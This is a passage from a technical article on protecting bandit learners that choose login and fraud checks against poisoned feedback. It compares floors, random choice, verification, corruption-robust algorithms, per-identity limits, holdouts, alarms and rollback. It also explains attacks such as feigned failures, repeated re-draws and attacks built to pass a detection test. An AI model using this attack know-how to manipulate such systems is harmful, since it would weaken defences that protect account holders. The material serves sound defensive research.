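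This is a strong result when rates are nearly constant, but an attacker can make $C$ large. Suppose fraud on the light check is 20% for 50,000 sessions, while the attacker behaves well, and 32% for the next 50,000. Then $C$ is $0.12\times 50{,}000=6{,}000$, compared with about 316 for $\sqrt T$. $C$ grows in proportion to the length of the two periods, so the bound no longer rules out violations that grow in proportion to time. Stradi and colleagues build on a 2009 result by Mannor and others, which shows that if the limits can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both its regret and its violations become negligible per round.

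The analysis also assumes that some mix of actions satisfies every limit in every round by some margin. An operator who can name such a mix in advance can make it the floor, so the learner does not need to discover it.

### What random choice adds

Unlike a floor, randomisation does not exclude any action, but it affects what an attacker can plan and what the operator can learn.

Randomising the choice of check makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for the next one. Randomisation alone doesn't protect the feedback, however, because hostile users still get some of the random checks.

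An exploration minimum guarantees every permitted check a fixed share of sessions, however bad its record looks. A check that the learner has dropped because of poisoned feedback can then recover, as in the earlier example with 10% exploration. The minimum also limits an attacker's success, because with three permitted checks and a minimum of 5% for each, the target action can never get more than 90% of sessions. The drawback is small. If the light check really is better, sending 5% of 1,000 daily logins to the strict check makes about five customers a day give up.

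Random choice also allows fair comparisons. Suppose the system records the probability $p_t$ with which it chose the action in each session. The operator can then estimate how well any other policy $\pi$ would have done on the same traffic:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{p_t}\,r_t(a_t).$$

If the strict check had a 5% chance of being chosen, each of its results counts twenty times in the estimate for a policy that always orders the strict check. This makes up for the nineteen sessions in twenty that did not get it, so the estimate is right on average. Epsilon-greedy gives the probabilities directly. With Thompson sampling, the operator can estimate them by repeating the draw many times for the same session.

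The large weights can also be a weakness. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas examined a safety test that accepts a new policy only if estimates like this one show, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the current policy. Their attacker adds made-up records to the data. The most effective record combines the highest possible reward with an action that the new policy takes often and the current one rarely, because such an action gives the record the largest weight.

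They tried this on a simple navigation task and a simulated diabetes treatment, with 1,500 genuine records each. Adding 49 false records, or 3.2% of the total, was enough to get a worse policy through the test. A variant of the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights failed after a single false record. Capping the weights helped. In the diabetes simulation, one setting of the cap raised the number of false records needed from 1 to 65. But the operator has to know an upper limit on the number of false records to set the cap correctly.

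An attacker at a login page has less control than this one, because the server draws the check. An action drawn with probability $p$ receives a weight of $\pi/p$, so $p$ cancels on average. Each hostile session therefore adds between 0 and 1 to the sum on average, like an honest one, and if 3% of sessions are hostile, they shift the estimate by at most 0.03 on average. This protection requires the operator to record every draw, including those for sessions that the user abandoned. If an attacker could reload the page until the light check appeared, and the log kept only the last draw, the attacker would again choose which action is recorded.

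### Random inspection of insurance claims

Insurers face a similar problem when they decide which claims to investigate. They learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it, and they usually pick the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compared this practice with random selection, in which each claim's chance of being investigated is proportional to its predicted probability of fraud.

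In their simulation, each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and the probability of fraud rose with both. The true weight of each feature was 1, but the insurer initially believed the weights were 2 and 1. They ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The usual strategy always picked a claim with the highest value of both features. Investigating such claims reveals only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as the true ones. The insurer's estimates settled on wrong values that further investigations did not correct. The random strategy picked varied claims, and its estimates settled on the true values.

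A second simulation compared the random strategy with Thompson sampling, which treated 50 groups of claims as separate actions. Thompson sampling soon learned which groups had a lot of fraud but misjudged those with little, because it rarely investigated them. This could matter if an adversary tries to hide among claims that look safe. However, the comparison favoured the random strategy because the simulated fraud followed the type of formula that the strategy assumed.

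Revelas and colleagues did not include fraudsters who adapt, and they have not proved that their strategy always learns the right values. They also point out that testing on real claims would require a sample that an insurer had investigated at random, which is hard to obtain.

Even so, random inspection can catch false claims that the usual strategy would miss. Suppose ten claims arrive in a day and the insurer can investigate one. The most suspicious has a 30% predicted probability of fraud and the other nine have 2% each. The usual strategy always investigates the first, so it never catches a false claim among the other nine. Under the random strategy, the first claim has a 62.5% chance of investigation and each of the others about 4.2%. If someone files one false claim with a 2% predicted probability on each of 50 such days, the insurer has an 88% chance of investigating at least one.

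### Random choices above the floor

Repetition helps the insurer because one investigation can expose a fraudster. At a login page, it helps the attacker, who needs only one light check. Suppose the system gives the strict check to 95% of risky logins and the light check to the other 5%, in order to keep learning about it, and draws again at every attempt. A hijacker can abandon the login whenever the strict check appears and then try again. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one light check is

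$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%.$$

A light check that the system issues only 5% of the time is thus available to almost anyone who is persistent.

The operator can prevent this by fixing the choice for each account. The server can calculate the draw from the account's number and a secret key, so that repeated attempts on an account always meet the same check. A hijacker who wants one particular account then has a 5% chance of meeting the light check instead of 92%. The draw has to stay fixed for a long time, because a new draw every month would raise the chance of at least one light check within a year to 46%.

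Fixing the choice doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't care which account they steal. Someone with 1,000 phished passwords would still find about 50 accounts behind the light check. The system should therefore choose at random only among checks above the floor, so that every account gets a check the operator considers sufficient. For these logins, it could choose at random between a prompt on the phone and a security key, but not between the prompt and a personal question.

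Abuse by account owners needs a different arrangement, because a scraper who owns 1,000 accounts could try each one once, keep the 50 that get a light response and discard the rest. The operator could instead tie the draw to something harder to replace, such as a verified phone number or payment card.

Fixed draws slow learning. The operator learns less about a check from fifty logins by one account than from one login by each of fifty accounts, because one account's logins all reflect the same person's habits. An operator who counted those logins as independent results would be overconfident, and a hostile user could exploit that by logging in often.

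### What a floor gives up

One objection to a floor is that it removes the benefit of learning in the sessions where the operator cares most about the choice of check. A floor is a hand-written rule, and Meta replaced such rules with a bandit because they did not adapt. If a floor requires the strict check for new devices and most people with new devices are honest, the service keeps annoying them even when a learner with accurate feedback would have chosen a lighter check.

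The objection is weaker when a learner with accurate data would choose the strict check anyway, as it would for new devices on the day with 100 hijacking attempts. The floor then costs nothing extra. On quiet days, it costs about €430 a day in the example. The floor applies to a tenth of honest logins, and the learner is free to choose for the rest.

A more serious problem is that attackers may learn to beat the minimum check. Instagram's bandit showed its warning notice less often to scrapers who had found a way past it, whereas a fixed rule would have kept showing it. The operator can reduce this risk by replacing the single minimum check with a set of strong checks and letting the learner choose among them. The learner can then move away from a check that has stopped working, and poisoned feedback can only move it to another strong one.

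A floor also prevents the system from learning that a lighter check would be good enough, since it never tries one on those sessions. The operator can test this separately on a small group of accounts with limited possible losses, for instance by capping payments. A person should review the results before the floor changes. If managers lower the floor whenever complaints increase, an attacker can poison their decisions in the same way as the bandit's, only more slowly.

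The right floor depends mainly on how soon the operator would notice that the learner had gone wrong. An anti-scraping team that sees abuse in its logs within a day can allow very light checks, because a mistake is short-lived. A payment company that waits months for fraud reports has more reason to accept the daily inconvenience of a high floor. Neither needs a floor for requests where even the weakest check can do little harm, such as a customer looking up opening hours.

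## Defences that verify, discount and monitor the feedback

A floor limits the harm a poisoned learner can do, but the learner still ranks the permitted checks by what users did. The operator can also protect that ranking by making the feedback more reliable or by detecting early when the ranking has gone wrong.

### Verifying a limited number of results

In the model that Rangi and colleagues use, an attacker can alter the reward in any session, but the learner can pay to see the true reward instead. Their algorithm, Secure-UCB, decides when to pay:

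1. It tries each check once and verifies the result.
2. For every later session, it picks the check with the highest average plus an uncertainty bonus. Both depend only on verified results.
3. It makes a cautious estimate of the gap between the best check and the runner-up. The estimate is zero as long as their confidence intervals overlap.
4. If the chosen check has fewer than $1200\log T/\text{gap}^2$ verified results, the algorithm verifies this one and adds it to the record. Otherwise it ignores the result.

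Unverified results never enter the averages, so altering them has no effect. The expected regret is of order $\log T$, the same as for UCB without an attacker, and so is the expected number of verifications. Rangi and colleagues also prove that the learner needs at least order $\log T$ verifications. An attacker can forge every result the learner does not verify, so only verified results are reliable, and with fewer than that some attack makes regret grow faster than $\log T$.

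A number of verifications of order $\log T$ can still be large. With a gap of 0.10 and a million sessions, the rule in step 4 allows about 1.66 million verifications for the leading check, so the algorithm would verify every session. The constants come from a proof that covers all cases, and a practical version could use smaller ones.

A simpler method from the same paper, Secure-ETC, verifies every result in an opening trial until one check is clearly best. It then uses that check for all remaining sessions and ignores feedback. This is very robust, but it assumes that the checks' true averages stay the same. Fraudsters change their methods, so a service would have to repeat the trial every few months, and the number of verifications would grow in proportion to time.

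Suppose the operator can verify feedback only $B$ times, however long the system runs, and the attacker can alter all unverified feedback. Rangi and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret over $T$ sessions with $K$ checks is then at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. With two checks and 5,000 verifications, $\sqrt{K/B}$ is 0.02. The learner cannot reliably distinguish checks whose average rewards differ by about that much, so it may use the wrong one in every session.

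*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, January 2026) studies several cooperating learners that recommend actions to each other. A learner can attach a confidence interval, calculated only from verified results, to each recommendation. The others discard any action whose interval lies entirely below another action's. Once the verification budget reaches order $K\log(\cdot)/\text{gap}^2$, all learners settle on the best action, and their regret no longer depends on how much feedback the attacker has corrupted.

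The proof's condition requires about 14,600 verified results per check, or about 29,000 for both (2.9% of all sessions), for a single system with the strict and the light check, a gap of 0.10, a million sessions and a 5% chance of error. In Shi's simulations with 20 actions and up to 20 learners, regret dropped sharply once the budget crossed the threshold.

### What a trusted outcome would be

A security team has to find an equivalent of the verified reward for each thing its own reward counts.

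Fraud is the easiest outcome to verify, because a bank may have settled the dispute or an investigator may have phoned the account's owner. If a user complains that a code never arrived, the service can check the phone company's delivery record. Counts of scraping come from the service's own request logs, so they need little further verification.

Abandonment is harder to verify because the record does not show why the person left. The operator could phone a sample of people who abandoned the strict check, but many would not answer. It could also recruit customers whose identity it has confirmed in person and give each a randomly chosen check. Their results would be genuine, but willing, long-standing customers may cope with checks better than new ones do.

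The choice of sessions to verify matters as much as the method. Shi's learners decide whether to verify a session before they receive its feedback, whereas fraud teams usually investigate after an alert or a complaint. Records from those investigations over-represent bad outcomes, so their averages would be wrong even if every finding were correct. The operator therefore also needs to verify a random sample of sessions.

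An investigation may reveal that a result was false without revealing the true one. Rangi and colleagues do not cover this case, because their learner always sees the true reward when it investigates. If an investigator finds that a complaint was invented, there is no real customer reaction to replace it with, so the sensible course is to delete the record.

### What verification misses

In the earlier example, honest sessions average 0.90 on the strict check and 0.80 on the light one. If the operator detects and deletes every feigned failure, an attacker can only influence the ranking by behaving well on the light check. Reversing the ranking then requires the attacker to supply more than half of the light check's sessions, compared with 9.1% of all sessions when feigned failures counted. Verification is therefore valuable even though it cannot detect an attacker who behaves well.

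The protection weakens when fraud reports arrive late. If the service has received only 65.5% of the reports, the light check appears to average 0.87, and well-behaved hostile sessions need to make up only 23% of the light check's results.

If the attacker also commits real fraud after passing the strict check, the hostile share needed is again 9.1%, but committing fraud costs the attacker far more than abandoning logins.

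### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

Other methods tolerate some misleading feedback and limit its effect. They measure it by the total corruption $C$, the sum of the differences between the rewards the learner recorded and those it should have recorded. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme began this work in 2018 with an algorithm that widens its confidence intervals to allow for corruption.

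The idea is easiest to follow when the operator knows $C$. With $N$ results for a check, corruption can move its average by at most $C/N$. Shi's bound for the error of an average, written for a single system, is

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{C}{N}.$$

The first term accounts for random variation and the second for corrupted feedback. A learner that uses the whole expression as its uncertainty bonus will not drop a good check too early, because the wider interval still contains the check's true average.

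This caution reduces the learner's performance even when nobody attacks. Ignoring chance, the learner stops choosing an inferior type of check once $2C/N$ is smaller than the gap $\Delta$ between that check and the best one. Until then it may use the inferior check up to $2C/\Delta$ times, losing $\Delta$ each time, so the total loss from each inferior type is up to $2C$. With $C=50$ and a gap of 0.10, the system may give out 1,000 extra light checks, some of which will go to thieves.

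In 2019 Gupta, Koren and Talwar published BARBAR, which doesn't need to know $C$. It divides time into phases and gives each action a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the action's gap from the best action as estimated in the previous phase. An action that looks 0.2 worse than the best gets a quarter as many trials as one that looks 0.1 worse. BARBAR never eliminates an action, and each new estimate uses only the latest phase's results, so the effect of early corruption fades. Its regret is of order $KC+(\log T)^2$, and Gupta and colleagues proved that regret of order $C$ is unavoidable.

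Rangi and colleagues combined this method with verification in Secure-BARBAR, which verifies the first $B/K$ results for each action and then keeps later averages close to the verified one. Suppose 1,000 verified results for each check give an average of 0.90 for the strict check and 0.80 for the light check. The margin around each average at 95% confidence is about 0.05. The learner's estimate then stays above about 0.851 for the strict check and below about 0.849 for the light check, so the strict check ranks higher whatever users do. Regret is at most the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt B$, apart from logarithmic factors.

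These results assume a weak attacker, who must corrupt a reward before the learner chooses an action. A user at a login page sees the check before deciding whether to fail it, so they are a strong attacker in their own sessions. Strong attackers cause more regret. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, also widen the confidence intervals, and find extra regret of order $KC$ if the learner is given a limit on $C$ and $KC^2$ otherwise. Without that limit, a total corruption of order $\sqrt T$ is enough to make regret grow in proportion to $T$.

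*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) also uses widened intervals, against an attacker who swaps actions. The algorithm needs an upper bound $A$ on the number of attacked rounds, and its regret is of order $\max\{\log T, A\}$. Widened intervals work for linear models too. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that Bogunovic and colleagues applied them to linear bandits, and Ding and colleagues to contextual ones, where the attacker may corrupt contexts as well as rewards.

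### When corruption grows with traffic

These guarantees become empty when hostile users supply a fixed share of the sessions. Take a million sessions, of which 10% are hostile and split evenly between the two checks. Compared with honest sessions, each hostile one shifts the strict check's record by 0.90 or the light check's by 0.20, so

$$C=50{,}000\times 0.90+50{,}000\times 0.20=55{,}000.$$

With two checks, $KC$ is 110,000. If the attacker completely controlled the system and made it use the light check in every session, the loss would be only $1{,}000{,}000\times 0.10=100{,}000$. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee therefore allows a larger loss than complete control would cause. If the learner doesn't know $C$, the bound is $KC^2$, which exceeds 100,000 after about 250 feigned failures.

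Shi proves that if corruption grows in proportion to the number of choices, no learner can make its average regret per session shrink to zero without clean data. Corruption-robust methods are useful against an attack that is brief or small compared with honest traffic. They also have an advantage over verification, because the corruption measure $C$ includes any departure from honest averages, whether or not the attacker's behaviour was genuine.

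In 2020, Guan and colleagues instead replaced averages with medians. Their method tolerates changes of any size to a reward, provided the attacker can make them only in a random share of rounds. Medians work well for measurements such as response times, where one extreme value can badly distort an average, but poorly for yes-or-no outcomes. If 90% of sessions succeed on one check and 80% on another, the median result is success for both, so the learner cannot rank them.

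### Smoothed responses

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proposes judging defences by their competitive ratio, which compares the reward the learner collects with what the best action would have earned. It uses this measure instead of regret because a strong attacker can increase the regret of any low-regret algorithm with little manipulation of the feedback.

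Zuo presents two defences that bring this ratio as close to 1 as the designer likes, provided that $C$ is a vanishing share of $T$. Both draw on the quantal response, a model from behavioural economics in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Suppose the odds between two checks are $e^{20\,d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their averages. If honest feedback gives the strict check an average of 0.90 and the other check 0.80, the strict check gets 88% of sessions. If poisoning lowers its recorded average to 0.72, it still gets 17%, and honest users in those sessions supply the results that correct the record.

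A guaranteed ratio of 0.85 would still allow complete capture, because a system that always uses the light check earns $0.80/0.90$, or 89% of the best possible reward. With a guaranteed ratio of 0.98, the system can use the light check in at most 18% of sessions. As with the other methods, the guarantee fails if a fixed share of traffic is hostile.

### Re-tuning the defence while under attack

Most of the defences so far have a setting, such as the assumed limit on corruption, and an attacker who learns the setting can adapt to it. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat the choice of setting as a learning problem in its own right. Each round goes as follows:

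1. The attacker chooses how to poison the rewards, and the defender chooses one of $D$ settings.
2. The defender computes a policy from the poisoned rewards, using that setting.
3. The attacker sees the setting and the policy. The defender learns how well the policy scores on the true rewards.
4. Both update their strategies.

The defender uses Exp3 to choose between the settings. Its loss compared with the best fixed setting is of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$, and Nika and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, even if the defender also sees the true rewards. If the true rewards vary only by chance, a second method reduces the loss to between order $T^{1/3}$ and order $\log T$, depending on how smoothly the attacker changes strategy. Defences that ignore how the attack works can have a loss proportional to the number of rounds.

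For a security team, a round might be a week and the setting might be the length of the training window. With five settings and 52 weeks, $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$ is about 20, so the guarantee still allows the team to lose the equivalent of about 20 perfect weeks out of 52. The method also needs the policy's true score in every round, which an operator whose feedback arrives months late does not have. An attacker who could also falsify that score could steer the defence itself, since Ma and Zhou showed that Exp3 follows corrupted feedback too.

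Certified defences come with a proof that a given amount of poisoning cannot change the outcome by more than a stated amount. *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers* objects that most of these proofs assume the attacker alters part of the data before training begins. Someone who poisons a system that keeps learning can watch how it responds and adjust.

### Limits on influence per identity

The thresholds in the earlier examples count sessions, which are easy for an attacker to generate. In the narrow context with 200 honest sessions a day, 21 hostile ones were enough to reverse the ranking. One account could supply them by logging in about every 70 minutes. If the operator lets each account contribute at most one result a day, the attacker needs 21 accounts. If accounts that share a device or a payment card also count as one, the attacker needs 21 devices and 21 cards.

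Under a daily limit, the same 21 identities can return the next day. A stricter rule could count each identity only once in a 30-day training window. The 6,000 honest sessions in that window might come from 3,000 people who log in twice each, which would leave 3,000 honest results. The attacker would then need more than a tenth of that number, or 301 identities, whereas without any limit one busy account could have supplied the 601 sessions. If an identity costs €5, a month of influence costs about €1,500, and weakening a check for such a small group may no longer be profitable.

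The limit works only as well as the operator can link accounts. Meta's system already uses the number of accounts on the same internet address as a feature, but a family, a library or a whole mobile network can share an address. Wrongly merging people's results does little harm, because they can still log in as usual and their behaviour just counts for less. Blocking every account on a shared address would be much worse for them.

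Attackers with many hijacked accounts or infected phones can still stay within the limit. The limit works equally well against feigned failure and feigned good behaviour because it doesn't depend on what a session contained.

The operator should also limit the size of each result. In the earlier table, where a complaint counted as ten failures, a hostile share of 1.0% was enough to rank the light check first. If no result can score below 0, the attacker needs a share of 16%. However, this limit also makes the system undercount honest annoyance, so the strict check appears to average 0.99 instead of 0.90.

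In a system that uses context, ten identities can still do a lot of damage if their sessions are unusual enough. In the shop example, ten failed purchases of €460 moved every payment above €145 to the light check. The operator could reduce a record's weight in proportion to how far its uncertainty $x^\top\Sigma x$ exceeds that of a typical payment. With €100 as the typical payment, each €460 purchase would count for about a fiftieth of a normal record, and the system would rank the light check first only for payments above roughly €2,300. The model would also learn more slowly from honest customers who make expensive purchases.

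### Holdout groups

The operator can compare the learner with a holdout group, a random share of sessions that a fixed policy handles and whose results stay out of training. Wilson and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested Meta's bandit against hand-written rules.

In the earlier example of delayed harm, theft occurred in 15% of 1,000 daily sessions and was reported after 30 days. The learner returned to the strict check only on day 116, after about 17,400 thefts. Suppose that 50 randomly chosen sessions a day always receive the strict check. Thieves abandon it and score 0, so this group averages $0.85\times 0.90=0.765$, while the learned policy averages 0.68. By day 35, the operator has final results for the first five days. The difference of 0.085 is about three times its standard error, so the operator can act after about 5,000 thefts.

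The holdout group would not have exposed the poisoning while it was happening. Hostile users were feigning failure in 20% of sessions, so the strict check would have averaged 0.72 in the holdout group too, and the comparison would have appeared to confirm the learner's mistake. The harm becomes visible in the comparison only after the attacker starts exploiting that mistake.

It needs enough relevant sessions. In a context with 200 sessions a day, five percent is ten sessions, so the same comparison would take about five times as long.

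### Alarms on choices and failures

An operator can look for the attack before it causes harm, because it changes the scores the learner learns from. In the example, the strict check's score is the share of users who complete it, so its average can fall below the light check's 0.80 only if more than 20% of users abandon it, twice the usual rate.

Suppose all sessions in the narrow context currently get the strict check. On a normal day, about 20 of the 200 honest users give up, with a standard deviation of about four. To reverse the ranking, the attacker must add 26 feigned failures a day. This raises the total to 46, more than six standard deviations above normal, so an alarm on abandonment would go off on the first day.

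If the checks differ by only 0.02, however, five extra failures a day are enough, and a rise from 20 to 25 is unremarkable. The extra 150 failures over a month stand out clearly if the operator compares whole months and the honest rate has not changed. An operator with 10,000 such contexts also has to choose the alarm threshold carefully, because at three standard deviations chance alone would set off more than a dozen alarms a day.

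Alarms on how often the system selects each check are noisier, because selection rates can swing for weeks without any known attack, as with Meta's new response on Facebook. A sudden drop can also be the right reaction, as when Instagram's photo check broke. An operator might let the system stop using a check immediately but require a person to approve the change within a few days. The reviewer could then look for a fault in the check and, if there was none, look at who had been failing it.

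### Re-scoring and rollback

Late fraud reports change old results, so the operator needs to keep the original records and rescore them. Each record should contain the context, the check, the system's probability of choosing that check and the provisional score. Every month the operator can retrain on sessions from four months ago, using final outcomes, and compare the new ranking with the one the system used at the time. If the rankings differ, the provisional scores were misleading.

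The operator can also correct for delayed fraud reports before they arrive. If 65.5% of fraud is normally known after 30 days, and 13.1% of the light check's sessions have a report by then, the final figure is probably 20%. This correction brings the light check's average back down from 0.87 to 0.80 and raises the hostile share needed for poisoning from 3.0% back to 9.1%. An attacker could defeat it by choosing victims who rarely read their statements. Re-scoring also doesn't affect the well-behaved sessions used for the poisoning.

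Rollback restores an earlier version of the model, but that version must date from before the poisoning began, which may be long before the alarm. In an earlier example, an attacker with 20% of the traffic needed about 14 days to reverse the ranking with a 30-day window. If the theft then goes unnoticed for another 35 days, only a copy at least 49 days old is clean. A payment company that waits 120 days for fraud reports would need copies going back more than four months.

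After restoring the model, the operator also has to exclude the suspect sessions in the log from retraining, or the system will learn from the same misleading records the next day and repeat its mistake. If the operator can't tell which sessions are suspect, it has to exclude everything from the period, which also discards what the system had learned about new kinds of fraud.

### Attacks built to pass a detection test

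An attacker who knows that the operator is watching will try to look normal. Wang, Wang and Wang studied this with a test that asks whether all results for an action could have come from one fixed distribution. After every round, the learner notes the action's average and the allowance $\beta(N)$ for random error in it, by the formula given earlier for fake records. It raises an alarm if no single value fits all the intervals so far:

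$$\bigcap_{j\le t}\bigl(\hat\mu_i(j)-\beta(N_i(j)),\ \hat\mu_i(j)+\beta(N_i(j))\bigr)=\emptyset.$$

If the true averages stay fixed and nobody attacks, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$. The test works because most published attacks push an action's rewards lower and lower, so later averages are inconsistent with earlier ones. In simulations with 10 and 30 actions, the test detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability.

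Wang, Wang and Wang then designed an attack that passes the test. Their attacker can alter every reward before it reaches the learner. For most actions, the attacker subtracts the same amount from every reward, starting with the first, so that the action looks as if it had always been poor. The exception is the action that the learner tries first. The attacker uses that action's first reward as a reference for lowering the others, and afterwards lowers the action's average only as far as the test allows.

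Against UCB and epsilon-greedy, any attack that stays undetected very probably fails if the first reward happens to exceed the target's true average by more than $\beta(1)$. If it exceeds the average by less, an attack can very probably succeed undetected, with a total change to the rewards of order $\log T$. Wang, Wang and Wang also constructed other bandit algorithms against which undetected attacks almost always work. They mention that the learner could restart its estimates after an alarm, but do not otherwise cover how it should respond.

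This condition does not protect a login page. With two checks, $\sigma=0.3$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is about 0.94. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the first reward can exceed the light check's average of 0.80 by at most 0.20. A group of users who fail the strict check at a steady rate from the day of its launch would therefore not trigger an alarm.

Suppose each check already has 10,000 trustworthy results from before the attack, which puts $\beta$ at about 0.02. Each average can then move by at most 0.041 without an alarm. The strict check's average stays above 0.859 and the light check's below 0.841, so no undetected attack can reverse the ranking, however long it lasts and whether the feedback is false or genuine. But a narrow context with 200 sessions a day needs 100 days to collect that many results for both checks. Changes in honest behaviour may move an average by more than 0.041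 in that time, and the test would treat the shift as an attack.

### How each defence handles the two channels

| Defence | False feedback, such as feigned failures | Strategic good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Verified results | Removes it where an investigation can establish the truth | No effect, because the behaviour is genuine |
| Corruption-robust bandits | Limit the damage if the total is small compared with traffic | The same |
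| Smoothed responses | Keep testing the discredited check, under the same condition | The same |
| Re-tuned defences | Help if the operator can see the policy's true score | Help only once the later abuse affects that score |
| Limits per identity | Turn 21 sessions into 21 identities | The same |
| Holdout group | Misled while the attack lasts, because hostile users fail there too | Exposes the later abuse once reports arrive |
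| Alarms and the test for a fixed distribution | Detect a sudden rise in failures, but not a steady rate since launch | Detect a sudden rise in good results, with the same gap |
| Re-scoring | Little effect | Corrects the scores of sessions that turn out to be fraud, not of those that prepared for it |
| Rollback | Undoes it if the operator also excludes the records | The same |
| Floor | Limits the harm per session whatever the learner believes | The same |
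| Random choice of check | Lets honest results correct the record after the attack stops | The same |
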